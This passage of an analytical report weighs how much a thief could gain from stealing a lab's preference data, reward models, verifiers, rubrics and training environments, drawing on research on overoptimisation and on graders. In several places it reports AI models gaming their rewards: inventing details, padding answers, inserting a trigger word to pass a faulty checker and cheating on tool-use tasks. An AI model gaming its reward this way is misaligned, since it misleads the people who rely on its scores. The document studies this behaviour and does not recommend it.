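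Later work treats the choice between on-policy and off-policy data as a matter of timing and cost. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that a model's needs change as preference training proceeds. Some developers start with off-policy pairs and switch later to the model's own answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy answers before training, has them labelled, and mixes them with existing off-policy pairs.

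Labelling is the expensive part of that compromise, and a stolen reward model would make it almost free. The thief would have their own model write several answers to each stolen prompt, score them with the reward model, and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The dataset and the reward model are therefore more useful together than separately, because the dataset supplies the prompts and a first round of training, and the reward model labels the answers that the thief's model gives afterwards.

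### Pairs from weak models can be enough

The value of a stolen preference dataset depends on what it adds beyond pairs that anyone could make with free models, and such pairs appear to provide a large part of the same effect. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. The Olmo 3 team built its preference pairs on this idea.

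A toy experiment shows the effect most clearly. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer three headings over two. The average rose to 81, even though every training answer had fewer headings than the model's original average. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

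The same thing happened with general quality, though the effect was smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as the 3-billion-parameter Llama or stronger. An 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before further training. Fine-tuning it on the remaining preferred answers lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5.

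The researchers then tried to match Tülu 3. They kept its starting model and prompts but replaced the answers and dropped GPT-4o's labels. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer, and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected answer. Generating the preferred answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the resulting model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers only had to be roughly as good as those of the model in training. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers mattered most.

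In the calculation of an attacker's share of the gap, this raises A0, the score achievable without the theft. If free pairs match the effect of a $10,000 labelled dataset, stealing such a dataset adds almost nothing on those benchmarks. The result comes from models with 8 billion parameters, tested mostly on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one cannot supply the particular judgements that a lab pays people to make, such as which borderline requests to refuse or what a lawyer would accept as a good contract clause. A stolen dataset of expert comparisons could be much harder to replace, but the published experiments don't measure how much harder.

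The model learned from its preference pairs to use more bold headings, and it used far more than were useful. Training against a reward model can go wrong in much the same way.

### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates. Past a certain point in training, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

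Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Because human labels are expensive, they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. The true gain in quality, R, followed

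R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n sampled answers.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.5, where the gain is 1.8. The gain falls to 1.3 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 12.2. An attacker watching only the stolen reward model's score would see steady improvement over this whole range.

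Larger reward models and more comparisons both increased the true gain. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the smaller one gained more. This slightly favours a thief with a weak model, which would gain more from the same reward model than a strong one would and, on this evidence, would be no more likely to over-optimise it.

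*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. A thief therefore can't avoid overoptimization by training directly on the preference comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They show that it grows roughly as

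√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two sets the limit. If K is small, the model hasn't moved far enough to benefit from everything in the comparisons. If K exceeds log M, further movement mostly exploits the reward model's errors. They tested the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain.

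A logarithm grows slowly, so part of a preference dataset can be nearly as useful as the whole. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, and with a tenth as many it is 10.3. By the formula alone, a thief who took that tenth would get about 90% of the gain from the full set. This is only a rough guide, because the fitted curves include an added constant and the experiments were limited. They covered best-of-n selection and an idealised calculation of reinforcement learning, but used no human labels and did not train the language model.

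A thief can use the same formula to decide when to stop training, without collecting new labels, by keeping the KL divergence near log M, or lower if the comparisons apply to only some of the new prompts. Someone who has stolen the dataset can find M by counting its rows, but someone who has only the reward model may not know it.

What a language model learns to exploit depends on the reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports an October 2026 experiment in which a language model learned to invent specific details when trained against one reward model and to deflect questions when trained against another. In both cases, the reward model gave high scores to something it could not check. A thief who knows little about how the lab built its reward model has to discover such faults from the results.

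### Retraining without the lab's labellers

Labs limit over-optimisation by retraining their reward models. As a language model improves, it writes answers unlike those that labellers compared, and the reward model's scores for the new answers become less reliable. The lab then collects comparisons of the new answers and updates the reward model. In simulations of this cycle, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that over-optimisation shrinks with each round, although the improvement starts to level off after three rounds.

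Preferences can also change. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research that models them as drifting over time. In that research, giving comparisons less weight as they aged kept the losses within bounds, while standard DPO did worse. A stolen reward model reflects preferences at one point in time, so it can't follow such changes.

A thief's simplest option is to stop training early or penalise movement away from the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists limits on drift and early-stopping signals among the main defences. These preserve the early gains, but as *Controllable AI* notes, a drift penalty does not repair a stale or exploitable reward. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. To decide when to stop, the thief could use tests with known answers or a few hundred human comparisons of its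 own.

A thief with the dataset could train several reward models and trust only the scores on which they broadly agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this approach. But in the later experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a run with an ensemble of reward models from different families produced worse answers than a run with no safeguard, and so did a run with a length penalty.

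In that experiment, frequent, random checks by a better judge improved quality with only a small penalty, while rare checks with a large penalty barely helped, even though the expected penalty was the same. A thief could pay for such checks, or use a strong public model for them, without rebuilding the lab's whole labelling operation.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a method that updates the reward model during training without new labels, using the language model's own answers. It scores a group of answers to each prompt, discards the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model to separate the rest more clearly. This could keep a stolen reward model suited to the attacker's model as that model changes. But the method adds no outside information about what people prefer, so the reward model's confident mistakes could persist or grow stronger.

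### An accurate reward model can still teach badly

A stolen reward model may produce little improvement even before over-optimisation sets in. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model with 17 different reward models. Some of these started from a Tülu model, and others from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, which shares Tülu's original base model but had different post-training. The table shows five of the 17, along with their results when used to pick the best of 16 answers. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

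| Reward model starts from | Trained on comparisons from | RewardBench 2 score | After reinforcement learning | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tülu | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama | Tülu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

The language model scored 54.1 before reinforcement learning. The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate on the benchmark, but they raised the language model's score by at most 2.3 points. Nine Tülu-based reward models whose training data included Tülu's comparisons raised it by between 5.4 and 6.6 points, even though one of them scored just 49.8 on the benchmark. If the score of Tülu 3's own DPO model, 60.3, is used as the lab's result, the three Llama-based reward models recovered 6%, 27% and 37% of the 6.2-point gap, and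 the nine Tülu-based ones recovered between 87% and 106%.

The third row of the table suggests that the comparisons have to suit the reinforcement learning run as well. The reward model in that row started from Tülu, but its training prompts (from Skywork, another public collection) differed from those in the run, and about half the usual gain disappeared.

These reward models all derive from the same Llama base, so the experiment doesn't cover a thief whose model comes from a different family. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that split text into different tokens because using them is complicated to implement. That is mainly an engineering problem, since software can convert text between the two sets of tokens, but a less closely related reward model might also give worse training results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model rather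 than use the finished model. The dataset is therefore more useful to a thief than the reward model, because the thief can use it to build a reward model on the language model it intends to train.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that the reward model's capacity mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the language model. Reward models from the same family gave the language model a fixed bonus, but it was no better at exploiting them. This finding concerns the risk of exploitation, while Malik and colleagues measured how much useful skill the language model gained, so they may both be right.

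*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why training against an accurate reward model can work poorly. Accuracy is how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough. In the earlier example with eight attempts at a coding problem, the model learned nothing when all eight received the same reward. It would learn almost as little from a reward model that ranked all eight correctly but gave them scores between 0.50 and 0.51.

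Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers that the model being trained is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement has a proven lower bound proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this bound.

The spread of a reward model's scores depends on which model writes the answers. A lab's reward model that has learned to tell excellent proofs from good ones might clearly separate the lab's own answers but give nearly the same low score to everything the thief's model writes. Razin and colleagues prove that training with one reward model can improve one language model quickly and a second very slowly, while another reward model does the opposite. They also trained several small Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the reward model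 that worked best varied with the language model.

Another of their experiments comes close to a thief's situation. They treated ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true standard of quality and had it label pairs of answers. They then trained new reward models on the labels and used them to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some of the reward models learned from pairs written by the Pythia model, and others from pairs written by other models.

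| Reward | Variance on the Pythia model's answers | Accuracy on those answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Pythia model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM used directly | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model trained on other models' answers scores higher on an ordinary benchmark, but it separated the Pythia model's own answers less well and ranked them less accurately. Training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. ArmoRM's accuracy is 100% by definition, since its scores were the standard. Even so, during the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the less accurate reward models improved true quality faster than training directly on ArmoRM's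 scores.

If ArmoRM is taken to represent the stolen reward model, the thief's best plan may be to label data with the stolen model. The thief would use it to score answers from their own model, turn the scores into preference pairs, and train a new reward model on those pairs from their own starting model. This would address both the mismatch in lineage and the low variance. However, the new reward model would copy the stolen one's mistakes and add some of its own. Razin and colleagues found that with long training against such a substitute, true quality stopped improving sooner and could start to fall. The thief would have to label fresh answers from time to time, and this would not correct the stolen model's own errors.

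### Picking the best of many answers

A thief can use a stolen reward model without training anything. The thief's model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the thief keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking matters, so small gaps between scores are not a problem. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose, but not always for reinforcement learning.

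Experiments by Malik and colleagues support this. The same Llama-based reward models that improved the Tülu model so little through reinforcement learning gave the best results when used to select from 16 of its answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. A thief could therefore use published benchmarks to judge how well a stolen reward model would select answers, but the same scores would predict little about its value for reinforcement learning.

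Selection is also harder to overdo. The KL divergence of picking the best of n answers is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Even 60,000 answers give only about 10. Suppose the constants in the over-optimisation formula for selection are α = 1 and β = 0.25, again invented. The true gain then peaks at n of about 150. Picking from 16 answers yields 90% of the peak gain, and picking from 1,000 yields 95%, with a slight loss from going too far. A thief who chose n badly would lose little, whereas reinforcement learning has no comparable brake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a further safeguard for large n, a penalty on answers that are unusual for the model.

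Selection is limited to answers the thief's model can already write. If that model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, a perfect reward model would find a correct answer among 16 attempts 97% of the time. If the thief's model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the figure is 1.6%. Selection therefore helps with problems the weaker model sometimes solves and does little for those it almost never solves. The thief also has to generate n answers for every question, which may be practical for a few valuable tasks but takes a lot of compute for a service with many users.

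To avoid doing that extra computation indefinitely, the thief can fine-tune its model on the selected answers. Malik and colleagues describe this as an established technique that Meta used for its Llama models. The thief's own model generated these answers, which removes the main weakness of fixed traces. However, each repetition of the cycle moves the model further from its starting point, and the reward model's errors accumulate much as they do in reinforcement learning.

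## Verifiers, grading models and task environments

Verifiers, grading models and task environments score answers against standards such as known results, tests or an expert's written criteria, which are more definite than the preferences behind a reward model. The checking software is often less valuable to a thief than the problems, reference answers and test data that come with it.

### What is scarce in each asset

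A checker for numerical answers takes minutes to write. It finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with an answer key, and the main difficulty is recognising equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form. Fixing such errors has brought only small gains in training. An add-on model that re-examines rejected answers raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and replacing a standard checker with a far more accurate one added 0.8 points. A lab's polished checker would therefore be of little use to a thief, who would gain mainly from hard problems with confirmed answers.

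Verifiers for code rely on tests, and good tests take work to write. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, pass rates fell by up to 29% because the original tests had let faulty programs pass. Language models can write tests, but in a 2026 audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a model were defective and rejected a known correct solution. A lab's hidden tests, which the model never sees while it works, are harder to replace than an answer checker.

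A rubric records expert judgement in a few kilobytes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. Someone without medical training would probably have given full marks to an answer of 780.

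If a lab's grading model is a general model with a prompt, the asset is a page of instructions, which a thief can give to another model. If the lab has trained the grader, the asset is a set of weights, as with a reward model.

An environment combines code, data and tests. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe an imitation of Excel in which a model has to build a pivot table and a grader compares the result with a reference. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a customer support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The parts are of little use separately. For example, the correct answer to a request to find every paid order depends on the database. A thief who steals the whole package gets a working copy of the environment, which a file of traces does not provide.

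Training in one such environment can improve a model considerably. A single pass through CoreCraft's training tasks raised the open model GLM 4.6's score from 25.4% to 36.8% on tasks it had not seen, and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. Surge AI, which made CoreCraft, sells training data and so has an interest in this result.

### One training step with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats one short step many thousands of times. Suppose a thief has stolen the repository task with the faulty median function. The thief's own model attempts the repair eight times, and the stolen tests give each attempt a reward r of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. In the most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the software then computes an advantage for each attempt:

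advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. These numbers set how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens. The software discards the attempts, and the slightly changed model moves on to the next task.

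Olmo's version of the method does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives rare successes more weight. In a group of eight attempts, a single pass gets +2.65, while each of four passes gets +1.00.

This step uses nothing from the lab except the task and its tests, since the thief's model writes the attempts.

An error in the tests goes straight into the weights. Suppose a third attempt reorders the user's list and the tests miss it. All three passing attempts now get +1.29, and training reinforces the faulty one as strongly as the correct ones. How much harm this does depends on whether the error follows a pattern. Random errors mostly weaken the signal, by a factor of roughly

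J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones keeps about 70% of the training signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0 on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance varies between models. An error that the model can learn to trigger does far more damage. When researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to include the word, and its true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

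A thief who steals only the problems could write a rough checker and lose little, as long as the checker's mistakes are close to random.

### DeepSeek's verifier for proofs

Many tasks have no final answer to compare with a reference answer. A mathematical proof, for example, is correct only if every step holds, and judging this takes expertise. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge proofs, then used it to train another model to write them.

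To train a verifier for mathematical proofs, DeepSeek began with 17,503 competition problems from a public website. One of its earlier models wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor gaps, or 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the gap between its prediction and the mathematicians' score.

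The verifier could still earn that reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while reporting flaws that didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore scored a sample of the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

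The proof writer then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and assess it, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

The second part of the reward depends on how close the model's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, and on whether the faults it lists are real. Suppose the verifier scores a proof at 0.5. If the model claims the proof is perfect, its reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. If it also gives the proof 0.5 and describes the gap accurately, its reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. Fixing the gap first raises the reward further.

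As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labeled proofs to train on. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verification step to check any faults it reported. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it received a 1. This procedure replaced the human experts entirely in the last two rounds of training.

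With a large amount of computation per problem, the finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

A thief who had the verifier would not need to collect experts' scores on proofs and reports or repeat the early rounds of training. The thief could also largely avoid the problem of a stale grader, because the enhanced verifier can perform meta-verification and so could label the thief's own proofs without experts. DeepSeek also started each proof writer from the verifier's weights, and from the second round it started the verifier from a checkpoint that could already write and verify proofs, so anyone who stole a late verifier would probably already have a strong proof writer. In this design, protecting the grader matters nearly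 as much as protecting the final weights, although DeepSeek has published the final model.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) come close to showing what a weaker model can gain from such material in *QED-Nano*. They consider DeepSeek's work difficult to reproduce without its training data and reward functions, so they built substitutes. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 proofs written by the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2. For reinforcement learning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, and a 20-billion-parameter open model graded the attempts. The table treats DeepSeekMath-V2 as the lab's model.

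| Benchmark | Qwen 4B | After proofs | After proofs and rubrics | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Share from proofs | Share from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench | 20.4 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 51% | 52% |
| ProofBench | 19.5 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 34% | 62% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) | 55.8 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 9% | 59% |

The teacher's proofs account for nearly the whole gain on the first benchmark, and reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of it on the third. Using both closed more than half of the gap with DeepSeek's model on each, although the team had neither DeepSeek's verifier nor its expert labels. The verifier and labels could have closed at most the remaining 38% to 48%, unless the small model overtook DeepSeek's, and some of that remainder must come from the difference in model size. These results call for caution because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the marking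 schemes and judged the final results. An experienced human evaluator who read a sample of the proofs mostly agreed with Gemini's marks and found no clear sign that the small model was exploiting the grading.

### What a file of rubrics is worth

A rubric turns a judgement into a reward by adding up criteria. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tested,

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria),

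with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose the median function's rubric makes correctness essential, leaving the input unchanged important, and a clear error on an empty list optional. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. One that meets only the second earns 0.35. Under pass-or-fail tests that covered everything, both would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Partial credit is especially useful to a thief whose model rarely gets everything right.

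The team used OpenAI models to write about 20,000 rubrics for medicine and as many for science, based on reference answers. Each rubric had 7.5 criteria on average. To compare model-written rubrics with ones written by people, the researchers used HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

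| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
| The same, but the grader also sees an expert answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, no expert answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics based on expert answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics beat fully machine-written ones by only 2.8 points, and rubrics that a model derived from expert answers did slightly better than the physicians'. Stealing the finished rubrics would therefore have added little for someone who already had the prompts and a good model to write criteria. The expert answers would have been more useful, but mainly for writing rubrics. A thief who fine-tuned directly on them would have scored 15 points lower.

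*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests that experts are replaceable in some areas. In that paper, 8-billion-parameter models trained with machine-written rubrics on 1,000 to 3,000 items outperformed rivals trained on about ten times as much data.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for expert rubrics. Domain experts wrote 1,000 prompts about work such as scheduling and business writing, with 10 to 40 criteria for each, and a second expert reviewed them. Training on these prompts and criteria raised the share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met by 15.5 percentage points, to within half a point of a Qwen model about 60 times its size without this training. Scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The whole training set would fit in a few megabytes, so it would be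 easy to copy unnoticed. These results too come from Surge AI. The study did not train a model on machine-written rubrics for the same prompts, so it is unknown how much of the gain required experts.

### The grader that applies the rubric

An attacker who steals a rubric still needs a model to grade answers against it, and a weak grader can undermine the training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then checked which criteria the trained model had met. On medical prompts, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Under the weak grader, the model's HealthBench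 score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Gunjal and colleagues used the weak grader both to train their models and to score them, so some of the gains in their table may reflect flaws the grader fails to detect. The strong grader is an open model, and even the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria. For tasks like these, an attacker who had stolen the rubrics would have little reason to steal a grader as well.

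Tasks that depend on taste may be different. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing with graders that compare two stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes to serve as the standard of quality, then had it label about 22,000 pairs of stories to train smaller graders. A 4-billion-parameter writing model peaked at an Elo rating of 961 when trained against one of these graders, also with 4 billion parameters, and at 476 with an untrained grader of the same kind. This comparison favours the trained grader, because the model that labelled its training data also judged the results. But the setup resembles a theft in that a thief's success at copying a lab would also depend on matching the lab's own standard.

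The more accurate graders often trained worse writing models. Graders that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the standard more often on fixed pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, graders that answered immediately produced better writing models. Larger graders usually produced better results, even when the grader was larger than the model being trained. A thief with a small model could therefore benefit from a lab's large grader, but the grader's accuracy would be a poor guide to how much it would help.

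Even an excellent grader can't enforce criteria that a rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong grader, judges using the rubric rated it higher than the original, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model's score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0 as its answers became four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

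The paper attributes the problem to how the method combines criteria into one number. A lab might correct for this with length limits, extra criteria or a second grader. Those corrections may be in the training code, which a thief with only the rubrics wouldn't have.

### Moving the assets to another model

A lab can patch the holes in its tests that its own models exploit, but another model may find different ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares how often models cheat on the same set of tool-use tasks. Two Claude models never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time, and the kinds of exploit varied between models. Training can also change how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the same model as R1-Zero before reinforcement learning. A thief's model might therefore rarely cheat at first but learn to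 do so during training.

Verifiers have many flaws that a model could exploit. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker got a known-incorrect repair past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A weaker model has some protection, because it can't exploit a flaw if it never produces the behaviour that triggers it. But reward hacking takes hold most easily when a model rarely earns rewards honestly, which would often be true of a weak model working on a strong lab's tasks.

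Training a model on stolen traces can teach it to cheat. In another experiment in their review, researchers fine-tuned six models on traces, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Someone who stole both traces and environments would have to check the traces for cheating before training on them.

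Task difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the lab's model solves a task 30% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success 99.7% of the time. If the thief's model solves it 0.5% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of 16 will include a success, and only 27% of groups of 64. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

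Labs also tend to drop tasks that have become easy. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and Qu and colleagues removed problems that their starting model solved at least 70% of the time, along with those it never solved. A lab's current tasks may therefore be too hard for a thief's model, and the retired ones may be more useful. The thief could also fine-tune the model on the lab's successful attempts first, which raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start, though how far this can take a weak base model is a separate question.

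Graders can also favour one way of writing. In one experiment, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. DeepSeek's proof writer gets no reward unless its output follows a fixed format, which a thief could teach their own model with a little fine-tuning. Rubrics can depend on a particular grader too, if they were tuned to it. When Mehta and colleagues built ComplexConstraints, they wrote a criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart". They reworded the criterion until the grader's judgement matched the author's. A different grader might misapply other criteria, so the thief would have to repeat some of this checking.

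A stolen verifier could catch a larger share of the errors in a thief's weaker model than in the lab's own, provided the errors are of a kind it has learned to recognise. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

### What tasks and environments cost to make

The best public price estimates come from interviews, because most contracts are secret. Barber and Denain report that tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, and rarely as much as $20,000. An imitation of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack may cost around $300,000, though one such environment can support hundreds of tasks. At these prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, plus the cost of the environments.

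Total spending is much larger. By September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to a press report that they cite. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors to help train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July 2026, it told investors that it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of nine months earlier, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

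Machines can do some of this work cheaply. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a guide to such environments, cites a system called AutoEnv that builds them for about $4 each. The interviewees doubted that cheap environments were good enough. One lab researcher complained of buggy, hastily generated websites that are useless for training, and others said the hard part was managing experts and checking their work at scale. A thief would get the results of that checking without having to do it, including many rounds of repairs to stop models from cheating.

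The thief would still have to pay for the training. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of using one task in one training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

Mechanize sells tasks and wants to show that good ones are worth their price. A thief running a small model on rented GPUs would also pay much less per token. But even at a tenth of the per-token price, one run over 10,000 long tasks would cost $480,000, so stealing the tasks would save the thief only part of the total cost.

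Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. Most of that premium presumably compensates the vendor for lost sales. Still, a lab that buys exclusive rights pays an extra three to four times the non-exclusive price to keep the same tasks from its competitors, and a theft would end that exclusivity.

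## What the attacker's base model and computing power limit

A thief who has a lab's traces, tests and graders still has to supply a base model and the computing power to train it. The choice of base model would matter a great deal if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities acquired in pretraining, because training with a stolen verifier could not then give a weak model abilities it lacked. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way.

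### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with answer keys and unit tests. An ordinary test score reflects how often a model succeeds in one attempt. To find out what a model can do at all, the team used pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the estimate for that problem is

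pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

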